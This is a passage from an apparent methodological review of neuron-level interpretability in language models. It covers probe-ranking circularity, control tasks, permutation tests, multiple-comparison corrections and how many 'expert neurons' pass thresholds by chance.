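*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) makes this criticism most thoroughly. Researchers commonly use a probe to rank neurons, then judge the ranking by the same probe's accuracy on the top k neurons. That accuracy depends on the quality of both the probe and the ranking, so it can be high when the neurons are badly chosen or low when they are well chosen.

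To pull these apart, they compared three ways of ranking neurons:

- **Linear** trains a linear probe and ranks each neuron by the average size of its weights.
- **Gaussian** trains a probe that assumes activations follow a bell curve for each label. It picks the neuron that classifies best by itself, then the neuron that adds most to that one, and so on.
- **Probeless**, their own proposal, trains nothing. It computes q(z), the average activation over words with label z, and ranks neurons by how far these averages lie apart:

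r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over pairs of labels z and z′

If a neuron averages 0.9 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense verbs, for example, its Probeless score for tense is 0.7.

They tested the rankings mainly on multilingual BERT, using layers 2, 7 and 12, which have 768 neurons each. The probes predicted grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number in nine languages, and there were 156 available combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they gave both the linear and the Gaussian probe up to 150 neurons from each of seven rankings: the three above, the same three reversed, and a random order.

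In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as they should. In the rest, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, once it had enough neurons, did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons. In other combinations, the linear probe beat the Gaussian probe in the same way, because few informative neurons had activations that fitted a bell curve. The Gaussian probe could then be less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

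Selectivity helps to explain the Gaussian probe's successes. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it was less selective than the linear probe in every combination and with every ranking, which suggests that it was memorising words. Memorising helps especially with parts of speech, because a large share of the words are pronouns, determiners and other function words from small, fixed classes. In most of the part-of-speech combinations, the Gaussian probe did outperform the linear probe regardless of the ranking.

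The rankings still contained information. With the probe held fixed, neurons from the top of a ranking generally did better than random ones. Under Probeless, the rankings for Spanish number and French number shared 70 of their top 100 neurons in layer 7, compared with 13 expected by chance. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the ranking from the Gaussian probe than with its own, even though the Gaussian probe was less selective. Testing each probe only on its own ranking would not have shown this.

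### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov also object that probing can find information in the activations that the model may not use. They therefore changed activations inside the model and recorded the word it then predicted. For tense, they counted a change from "makes" to "made" as a success, because only the tense differs, and a change to "make" or "prepared" as an error.

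In most cases, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, could be set to zero without affecting the predictions, whichever ranking was used. When predictions did change, the new words were mostly common words or stray punctuation.

A different intervention worked much better. It shifts the set S of chosen neurons from their average for one label towards, and well past, their average for another:

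h_S ← h_S + α (q(z′) − q(z))

Here h_S is the list of the chosen neurons' activations, and α is larger for higher-ranked neurons, up to 8. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions changed in the right way. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of predictions, and 0% changed in the right way.

For layer 12, the table shows the share of predictions that changed in the right way at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons is in brackets.

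| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

The Gaussian ranking, which had done well in the probing tests for small sets of neurons, now generally came last. Probeless, which had usually trailed the other two rankings, came first in most cases. Reversed rankings had no effect on the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same.

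That conclusion seems sound, but the advantage of Probeless is less certain. Probeless ranks neurons by the gap between their averages, and the intervention changes each neuron in proportion to that gap, so Probeless picks the neurons that the intervention changes most. Some of its advantage may come from these larger changes. It also caused more errors of the wrong kind than the other rankings, as larger changes would be expected to do. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless overall, and for English tense in layer 7 it did much better, at 34% to 9%. All of these effects also required changing groups of neurons, usually dozens, so they are not evidence about any individual neuron.

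### When the test resembles the method

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) argued that judging neurons with a classifier favours rankings that came from a classifier. They treated each part of speech as a yes-or-no concept, with equal numbers of positive and negative words, so chance accuracy was 0.5. They trained a plain linear probe on the top neurons from several rankings of BERT's neurons.

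Ridge and Lasso rank neurons by their weights in linear probes. Ridge tends to spread weight over neurons that carry similar information, while Lasso concentrates it on a few. IoU, like Probeless, uses activations directly. It measures the overlap between the words on which a neuron is highly active and the words that belong to the concept.

| Ranking | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Agreement with other methods |
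|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.362 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.473 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.532 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 |

The two rankings from probes score highest with 30 neurons, but the margins are small. Lasso is one point ahead of Probeless, and with 100 neurons the two are level. The evidence for bias therefore comes mostly from Ridge, which may just be good at finding groups of neurons that work well together. The bottom row is a bigger problem for the usual method of evaluation, because 100 random neurons gave an accuracy of 0.92, as high as the 30 that Probeless ranked highest.

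Fan and colleagues proposed judging methods by a vote instead of by accuracy. Each method's top neurons earn points according to their rank, and these points determine a combined ranking. A method's score is the overlap between its top neurons and the combined ranking of the other methods. The last column of the table gives these scores, averaged over three layers. Probeless scored highest, and Ridge, which had the highest accuracy, scored below IoU.

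Agreement between methods does not prove that they are correct either. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, several similar methods could vote together, and a method that found an entirely different set of neurons would score badly even if it was right. The methods also all use the same labelled words. If another property correlates with the concept in those words, the methods may well all agree on neurons that track that property instead.

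The three neuron studies also share a limitation as criticism of expert neurons. They count every coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, whereas Suau and colleagues had the most success in the wide middle layer of the MLP. The figures for random neurons might be different there, but the faults in the evaluation method would remain.

### Objections to control tasks

Control tasks have also drawn criticism. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise an experimental objection in *Probing via Prompting*. They learned a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, that gets GPT-2 itself to produce the part-of-speech tag, instead of training a separate probe. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, both on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

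| Method | Trained: real (%) | Trained: control (%) | Selectivity | Random weights: real (%) | Random weights: control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two standard checks give conflicting results for prompting. On the model with random weights, prompting barely beat guessing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn the least on its own. But it also had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, because it learned 74.48% of the random tags. Control accuracy fell sharply for all three methods when Li and colleagues removed what GPT-2 had learned, contrary to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe could learn random tags. A trained model has no information about the random tags, but its activations can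 make words much easier to tell apart, which is most of what the control task requires.

So control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already relied on this, since random tags were harder for the same probe to learn from the second layer than from the first. Selectivity is more safely read as a property of the probe and the activations together. A low value still means that the pair could have produced the score from word identity, but it doesn't show whether the probe or the activations are responsible.

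Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the question itself. They define the aim of probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average cross-entropy in predicting tags can never be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives an estimate of the information R carries about the tag that is never too high. A better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse, and the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it" is a false dichotomy.

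Pimentel and colleagues also objected that control tasks give each word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a problem about language. The ideal solver is then a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns a word's tag from training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language.

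Their alternative, a control function, keeps the labels but replaces each word's activations, which depend on the sentence, with a vector that depends only on the word. They then measure how much information about the tag is lost. For multilingual BERT, the estimated loss was positive in only five of eleven languages when they used fastText word vectors, and it never exceeded 9% of the uncertainty about the tag. When the label was instead the type of grammatical link between two words, the loss was positive in every language, but the highest was only 12%, in English. These results support Hewitt and Liang's original worry, because they confirm how well a probe can do using word identity alone.

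Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by writing out the probe's error:

error = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The KL term measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictions from R. A low error can come from activations that contain a lot of information or from a probe that extracts it well, so two sets of activations that give the same error may not be equally informative. Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that if one measures selectivity with cross-entropy, control tasks and control functions are off by nearly the same amount. Apart from a constant, each is off by the difference between the KL terms of the real and control probes. This difference is small when the probe fits both tasks about equally well, but nobody can compute it exactly.

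The experiments support this defence less strongly than the algebra does. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gives correlations of 0.06 to 0.18, but all of these correlations are low by ordinary standards.

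Much of this dispute does not apply to single neurons. Pimentel and colleagues proved that if every word in every sentence gets its own unique activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, so asking whether the information is present is pointless. They recommended studying how easily it can be extracted. A search for expert neurons already does this in an extreme form, because it allows only one cut-off on one neuron's activation.

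*Conditional probing* (2021) improves on subtracting a baseline probe's score from the score of a probe trained on activations. Both probes receive the baseline information, such as the identity of the word, and only one also receives the activations. The difference between their scores measures what the activations add. With plain subtraction, activations that are exactly as predictive as the baseline would score zero, even if the two carried completely different information. One could test a supposed chess neuron in the same way, by checking whether its activation improves a prediction that already uses the names of the pieces.

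### Fitting the control to the suspected confound

Researchers still use control tasks widely, and they sometimes change a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), MLP probes seemed to find object colour in all six models, with the right answer among the top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. Probes trained on the control labels did as well or better in every model, so the paper reported no finding for colour. For a task that involved naming the broader category a word belongs to, selectivity was as high as 0.77.

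Some researchers do not use control tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects them for its probes of character counts, arguing that there is no word-to-label mapping for the probes to memorise and that a single linear layer has very little capacity. The first argument may well hold, but the second is less convincing, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71% of the random tags.

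The more serious limit is that random labels test for memorization and luck but do not detect confounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates the case when it describes high selectivity as a sign that activations genuinely encode the target property. If the negatives did not include the bishop in the chapel and the queen in parliament, the neuron for the names of chess pieces would separate the real labels perfectly and do badly on random ones, so it would look like a highly selective chess neuron.

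Shuffling labels example by example also fails to rule out shortcuts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes for parity (whether a running count is odd or even) scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, against at least 99.97% for the real probes. This firmly rules out luck. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the input, including any shortcut, so a probe that relied on a shortcut would also fail on shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) pairs shuffled labels with a control for wording, a classifier that has no access to the model and predicts the labels from sequences of three to five characters in the text. If that classifier matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond surface wording.

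A control can also test one specific alternative explanation, as Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had a model reason step by step, copied its internal state at each token into a run where it had to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted from the state alone whether copying it would produce a correct answer. The probe's average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

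States from early in the reasoning produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this possible confound. The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's true success rate and leaves a probe nothing else to learn.

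| Model | Real labels (AUROC) | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the states reveal something about position. The within-position control shows that this information is of little use for the real task, since a probe using success rates by position scores only slightly above chance. All 50 probes, one per task and model, beat the within-position control. The narrowest margin was 0.04, for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe scored 0.52, close to chance.

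These controls rule out only position, so each other possible confound needs its own control. The same design would work for expert neurons. To test for the effect of sentence length, for example, one can shuffle the concept labels among sentences of equal length, rerun the whole search, and record the best neuron's score.

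## How many neurons pass a threshold by chance

Rerunning a search with random labels shows how well the best neuron can score by luck. For neurons unrelated to the concept, a simple probability calculation gives a good estimate of this score without rerunning the search. The score depends mostly on the number of sentences in the concept set, and much less on the number of neurons.

### A neuron cannot memorise labels, but a search can

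A classifier made of one neuron and a cut-off can label a set of sentences in only a few ways. Twenty sentences can be labelled positive or negative in about a million ways (2²⁰). A neuron puts the sentences in one order, and moving the cut-off along that order, with either side as positive, produces only 40 of those labellings. A neuron picked in advance therefore has almost no chance of fitting random labels.

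A search over many units can in effect memorise the labels, even though each unit is too simple to do so. If ten of the sentences are positive and ten negative, there are 184,756 possible labellings. Each unit can produce two of them, with either its top ten or its bottom ten sentences as the positives, so the 414,720 units of GPT-2 Large allow 829,440 tries. If the units ordered the sentences independently, the probability that at least one would fit any given labelling perfectly would be about 99%.

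### What luck alone produces

If a unit's activation is unrelated to the concept, every ordering of the positives and negatives is equally likely. With ten of each, the chance that every positive ranks above every negative is 1 in 184,756. Among 414,720 units, about two should therefore reach an AP and AUROC of exactly 1 by chance.

Many more units pass lower thresholds by chance. An unrelated unit labels each of 100 balanced examples correctly with probability 1/2, so it gets at least 60 right with probability 0.0284. About 11,800 units would pass a threshold of 60% accuracy, about 16 would reach 70%, and most likely none would reach 75%. Also counting units that are reliably wrong, as Wang and colleagues do, doubles these numbers. With 1,000 examples instead of 100, the expected number of units at 60% falls below 0.0001.

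For AUROC, the scores of unrelated units follow roughly a bell curve around 0.5, with standard deviation

SD = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

where m is the number of positives and n the number of negatives. With 100 of each, this is about 0.041. The largest of 414,720 values from a bell curve typically lies a little over 4.6 standard deviations above the average, so the luckiest unit reaches about 0.69.

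| Positives + negatives | SD of AUROC by chance | Luckiest of 414,720 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 0.132 | 1.00 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 100 + 100 | 0.041 | 0.69 |
| 400 + 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.58 |

Model size has little effect on the highest score a unit reaches by chance. GPT-2 Small has 82,944 units of the same kinds, a fifth as many, and with 100 sentences of each type that score would be only about 0.01 lower.

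These figures treat units as independent, but the activations of many units in a model are correlated. The expected counts are still correct, because correlation doesn't change the average number of units that pass. It does make the count vary more between random labellings, so far more than 11,800 units might pass under one and far fewer under another. The best score also tends to be somewhat lower than in the table, because correlated units amount to fewer independent tries.

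### Where published thresholds fall

Chance AP on a balanced set is about 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5, slightly over half of all units would count as "experts" by chance. In GPT-2 Large, that is more than 200,000 units.

Fedzechkina and colleagues used AP thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and described the lowest as "classification accuracy above chance". They also treated 0.5 as the line between neurons that are positively and negatively associated with a concept. Chance on their sets of 400 positives and 1,000 negatives was about 0.29, whereas both descriptions assume a balanced set. For large sets, the standard deviation of AP by chance is roughly √(π(1 − π)/N), where π is the share of positives and N the number of sentences. This is 0.012 for their sets, so their lowest threshold was about 17 standard deviations above chance, much stricter than their description suggests.

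The sentences were not fully independent, since one language model wrote them all from two prompts per concept and many probably resemble each other. Even if the 1,400 sentences carried only as much information as 140 independent ones, an AP of 0.5 would still be about five standard deviations above chance. Most of the neurons that pass therefore do not pass by chance, but they may be weak detectors, since an AP of 0.5 on these sets corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.71 if activations follow normal distributions.

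The thresholds Suau and colleagues used are usually even harder to pass by chance. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the smallest balanced set they allowed, an AP of 0.95 requires an AUROC of at least about 0.90. An unrelated unit has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of reaching that, and the study computed fewer than 10⁹ scores for GPT-2 Large. Chance therefore cannot explain why a median of seven units per concept reached that level.

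One exception is a dataset with 1,000 positives and 100 negatives, which the paper's rules also permit. Chance AP would then be 0.91, and the highest AP among 414,720 unrelated units would be about 0.94, just short of the threshold. This could matter only for the harder concepts, whose negatives must contain the keyword in another sense and may be scarce. For the other concepts, negatives are sentences without the keyword, which are easy to find. Even with this imbalance, unrelated units would not reach the stricter thresholds of 0.985 and 0.997 by chance.

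The objection that neurons pass a threshold by chance is much stronger when the dataset is small. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses 12 positive and 48 negative statements per trait. With so few statements, the best of several hundred thousand unrelated neurons would have an AUROC of roughly 0.9 by chance. Keeping the top 1,000 neurons for each trait doesn't prevent this, because the search would return 1,000 neurons even if the labels were random.

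A low threshold does less harm if the researcher uses the scores as weights. The proportional scaling in *Whispering Experts* would affect the half of all unrelated neurons that score above an AUROC of 0.5 by chance. But with scores based on 2,500 comments, these neurons would exceed 0.5 by only about 0.01 on average, so the method would reduce their output by about 2%.

Critics are right that a search over many neurons can produce high scores by chance if the sentence sets are small or the threshold is close to what a random neuron would score. Chance can't explain an AP of 0.95 on several hundred reasonably balanced sentences, so critics who dispute the labels of those neurons need another explanation for the score.

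### Shuffling the labels

The calculations above assume independent sentences, which real concept sets rarely provide. Shuffling the labels, known as a permutation test, replaces the theory with a measurement on the actual activations:

1. Run the model once and store every neuron's pooled activation on every sentence.
2. Score all the neurons with the real labels. Record the best score and the number of neurons above the threshold.
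3. Shuffle the labels among the sentences, keeping the number of positives the same, and score all the neurons again.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles, b, whose best score was at least as high as the real one, and compute p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

If none of 999 shuffles produces a best neuron that scores as high as the real one, p is 0.001. The method compares the best real neuron with the best neuron from each shuffled search, so it already accounts for the number of neurons. It also accounts for correlations between neurons, because shuffling leaves the stored activations unchanged. The extra computation is modest because shuffling doesn't require running the model over the sentences again, which Suau and colleagues report is the most demanding step of their search.

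*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, tests its best location this way. It looks for the location with the highest correlation among 1,089 candidates, and warns that any claim about the best of so many suffers from the "winner's curse", because the highest correlation is partly due to chance and so overstates the true one.

When a search covers many concepts, the labels may depend on each other. For example, a sentence about dogs is usually also about animals. Shuffling each concept's labels separately would break that link, so *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding interpretable neurons, applies the same shuffle to all the concepts, which keeps each sentence's labels together. This requires only that the sentences be interchangeable if the activations are unrelated to the labels.

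That assumption fails when sentences come in groups. Ten rewordings of one sentence give much less information than ten separate sentences, so one should shuffle labels between groups. *Readable, Faithful, Used* takes a similar precaution in its intervention experiments. Each type of identity has 12 pairs of personas with 20 questions per pair, and the study bases its p-values on the 12 pairs instead of the 240 items because questions within a pair share the quirks of the same personas.

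### Scoring on new sentences

Another check is to pick neurons using one set of sentences and score them on another. An unrelated neuron that did well on the first set has no advantage on the second. In the earlier example, the 11,800 neurons that passed by chance would average 50% on 100 new examples.

But about 340 of the 11,800 neurons would reach 60% again by chance, and about 10 of those would do so a third time. New data gives an unbiased estimate of one neuron's score, but a researcher who retests thousands of candidates still has to correct for how many there are.

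*To See or To Please* (2026) shows how clearly a test on new examples can reveal that a probe's labels were random. Probes were trained on the internal states of three vision-language models, with a random label for each of 1,000 examples. On examples left out of training, their accuracy averaged about 48% for each model, and no layer exceeded 53%. Probes trained on the same states with real labels, for whether the model had seen the image, reached at least 99%. Unlike the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task, these random labels had no pattern that a probe could memorise and apply to new examples.

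How the data is split also matters. *Readable, Faithful, Used* chooses its locations on three sentence templates and scores them on a fourth, and separately splits the identity groups in half 200 times. Its main results are the scores on new data. Testing on a new template is harder than testing on a random half of the sentences, because a neuron that responds only to one template's wording should fail.

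### Correcting for the number of tries

When each neuron has a p-value, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 414,720 units, labeling as experts only those with p below 0.05/414,720, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, keeps the chance of even one false expert below 5%.

With enough sentences, this correction raises the required AUROC only modestly. With 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, a single unit named in advance needs an AUROC of about 0.57 to be significant, and the best of 414,720 units needs about 0.71. Correcting for all 1,641 concepts as well, which makes about 680 million tests, raises the threshold only to about 0.76. With ten positives and ten negatives, no unit can pass, because even perfect separation gives a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high after correction.

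Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for somebody who wants a group of neurons and can tolerate a few bad ones. A false-discovery-rate correction instead limits the expected share of lucky neurons among those that pass. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of all M tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / M

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and q is the tolerated share, such as 0.05. The first k neurons pass. In the example with 60% accuracy, luck alone supplies 11,800 units, so at least 236,000 would have to reach 60% before the method accepted that threshold.

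Correcting for multiple comparisons may change very little in practice. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) tested whether forcing sets of concept neurons steers a model better than forcing random sets of the same size. Before correction, 43 of 72 labels were significant at p < 0.05, while chance alone would produce three or four. The correction removed one, the label for English in Qwen2.5-Omni. But this test was about steering, and it made 72 comparisons, far fewer than a search over every neuron would make.

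### When being ranked first proves nothing

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) includes a correction of this kind in its search. The study used hospital emergency records and TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN has 2,304 neurons, 192 in each of its 12 layers. The concepts were broad groups of diagnosis codes, such as transport accidents.

For each concept, they ranked all N neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the diagnosis. The neuron with rank r gets a "surprisal" of −log(r/N), so higher-ranked neurons score higher. They then computed the share, s, of a neuron's total surprisal that comes from one concept. They call this share selectivity, in the sense that the neuron responds to only one concept. Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a comparison with a control task.

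If neurons and concepts were unrelated, a share of at least s would occur with probability (1 − s)^(C−1), where C is the number of concepts. After Bonferroni correction over both measures and all the pairs of neurons and concepts, the p-value is

p = 2NC × min(r/N, (1 − s)^(C−1)), capped at 1

For each of four prediction tasks, the table shows the pair that did best on the two measures together. The ranks follow from the reported surprisals.

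| Task | Concept | Rank of neuron (of 2,304) | Share s | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital conditions | 5 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospital admission | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four are significant. The neuron in the last row ranked first for transport accidents but still has a p-value of 1. This is because the best possible rank gives r/N = 1/N, and multiplying by 2NC leaves 2C, which is always above 1. Some neuron has to come first even if all of them are noise, so rank alone can never be significant. The same applies to any study that takes the top neurons without checking their scores against chance.

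Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their formula assumes scores are independent across neurons and concepts, which is unlikely when the neurons belong to one network and the concepts are diagnoses in a hierarchy. The first result has a wide margin, but the second could well depend on that assumption. *ConceptTracer* keeps the same two measures but replaces the formula with shuffled labels, which is the better approach. In any case, the shares are moderate, and Knauer and Rodner report finding no neuron that responds almost exclusively to one concept.

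### The missing count, and what untrained models show

The most useful number for this dispute would be how many neurons in a language model qualify as experts when the labels are random. No study of expert neurons seems to have published it. Suau and colleagues do not report a search with shuffled labels, and the arithmetic above is only a substitute for one.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) makes such a count for much smaller networks, trained on artificial data instead of text. It scores how far each neuron specialises in one feature, then repeats the count for neurons whose weights point in random directions. At most about one in four million random neurons passes a threshold of 0.9, and each network has only 4,096 neurons. None of 5,000 randomisations produced as large a share of specialised neurons as the trained networks have.

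Language-model researchers have more often compared a trained model with an untrained one than shuffled the labels. This comparison keeps the real labels, so any differences in wording between positive and negative examples remain, and even a model with random weights carries some of them into its neurons' activations. The number of neurons that pass the threshold in an untrained model therefore reflects both chance and surface wording.

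Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, applied the expert search to BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, at several points in its training. They used 200 concepts from the same source as Suau and colleagues. In the untrained model, the first layer held the largest share of the top 500 experts, whereas chance alone would spread them evenly across the layers. They attribute this to an untrained model being able to pick up only overlapping words, which are easiest to detect in the first layer. The pattern became stronger early in training, and the experts had shifted towards later layers only by step 100,000.

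Because they always took the top 500 neurons, their results do not show how many untrained neurons would pass a threshold. They did include a good check against luck by repeating the search on translations of the sentences. In the trained model, about a sixth of the top 500 neurons for a concept in one language (over 80) were also in the top 500 in another. Two random sets of 500 from roughly 100,000 neurons would share only two or three.

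Fedzechkina and colleagues came close to reporting the missing count. They plotted the number of experts in Pythia at each stage, including the first training step, but discussed only how the number varies with model size and threshold. Their test of hierarchy gives some indirect evidence. After one step, none of the experts for "animal" were among the experts shared by the four kinds of animal in any of the three models, compared with 42% in the largest trained model.

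Wang and colleagues provide the clearest numbers. They looked for "skill neurons", whose activation predicts the right answer to a task, in the transformer RoBERTa-Base. They placed extra vectors, called a prompt, before the input and measured each neuron's activation on those vectors. They compared an untrained copy of the model with random prompts, the trained model with random prompts, and the trained model with prompts tuned to the task. SST-2, IMDB and Tweet test sentiment, MNLI and QNLI test logical relations between sentences, and AG News and DBpedia test topic classification.

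| Task | Random guess (%) | Untrained model (%) | Trained, random prompts (%) | Trained, tuned prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

For most tasks, the trained model's best neurons score far higher than the untrained model's, so searching the same number of neurons doesn't produce high scores by itself. The untrained model's scores are also a fairer baseline than random guessing, because the scoring method uses whichever prompt vector works best and counts a reliably wrong neuron as right, which raises even unrelated neurons above 50%.

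The exception is Tweet, where the trained model did no better than the untrained one with random prompts. The untrained model scored 48.3%, which would have looked like a success compared with random guessing. But its score was identical in all five trials, which suggests that the classifier was giving the most common answer every time.

A search for predictive neurons can also fail in a trained model. When Wang and colleagues used a neuron's average or maximum activation on the input words, as earlier studies had, they found almost no neurons that were highly predictive of sentiment in film reviews. This is further evidence that having many neurons does not guarantee that one of them will predict a concept well.

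### Random neurons that score well above 0.5

Another baseline is to pick neurons at random from the trained model. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this for five recent models in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*. The positive prompts gave a record of a website's domain name and IP address and asked the model to copy one of the two. The negative prompts asked something else about the same record, or posed an arithmetic question without any record. Their "neurons" were single dimensions of an attention head's output, whereas most of this debate concerns MLP neurons.

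They first found the heads that mattered for the task, then chose the dimension within them whose removal most damaged the model's answers. The second column below gives the AUROC of a one-neuron classifier on that dimension. The next two columns give the average AUROC for 20 random dimensions from the same head and for 20 from any head. The last column shows how the chosen dimension's classifier performed, without retraining, on internet address records from another source and on trivia questions.

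| Model | Chosen neuron | Random, same head | Random, any head | Chosen neuron, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.654 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.744 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.724 | 0.463 |

Random dimensions had average AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75, above the theoretical chance level of 0.5. This is probably because the positive and negative prompts differ in so many ways that nearly any dimension picks up some of the difference. Sampling luck would not raise the average that much on held-out examples. An AUROC of 0.7 on such a test is therefore typical for an ordinary neuron. In Qwen3-8B, the chosen dimension scored 0.665, no better than a random one, even though the whole head scored 1.000.

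In the other four models, the chosen dimension beat both averages, and Kadir and colleagues conclude that this particular neuron carries the signal. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores of random dimensions varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.20, and the chosen dimensions were only 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations above average. At 1.3, a fair number of random dimensions could do as well. The number of random dimensions that reached 0.97 or more would be more informative. A neuron chosen by its AUROC should be compared with the best of an equally large random selection, which is a stricter test still.

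The last column shows that three of the five chosen neurons scored below 0.5 on the new source, a failure that none of the corrections for luck would detect. The neuron in Qwen3.5-9B fell from 1.000 to 0.285, so it tended to rank negatives above positives on the new source. Luck can't explain its perfect score on hundreds of held-out examples, so it must have responded to something that reliably accompanied the positive prompts in the first source and was more common among the negatives in the second.

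## Whether a passing neuron responds to the concept or to something that goes with it

A neuron that responds to something that usually accompanies a concept can get a near-perfect score on any number of sentences, so larger concept sets and stricter thresholds do not help. The most obvious thing to accompany a concept is the word for it. Suppose every positive example contains the word "chess", and a neuron is active in exactly those sentences that contain that word. Its score then depends on how many negatives contain the word too. If π is the share of positives in the set and w is the share of negatives that contain the word, then

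AP ≈ π / (π + w(1 − π)) and AUROC = 1 − w/2

If no negative contains the word, both scores are 1. In a balanced set, AP stays above 0.95 until more than about 5% of the negatives contain the word, and it falls to chance, 0.5, only when all of them do. Adding a few such negatives to a large set therefore won't reveal that a neuron detects only the word.

### The same word in another sense

Suau and colleagues built two kinds of concept sets, which differ in whether the negative examples contain the keyword. For the 1,344 easier concepts, which they call sense concepts, none do (w = 0), so a pure word detector would get an AP of 1. For the 297 harder ones, the homograph concepts, every negative uses the keyword in another sense (w = 1), so the same detector would score at chance.

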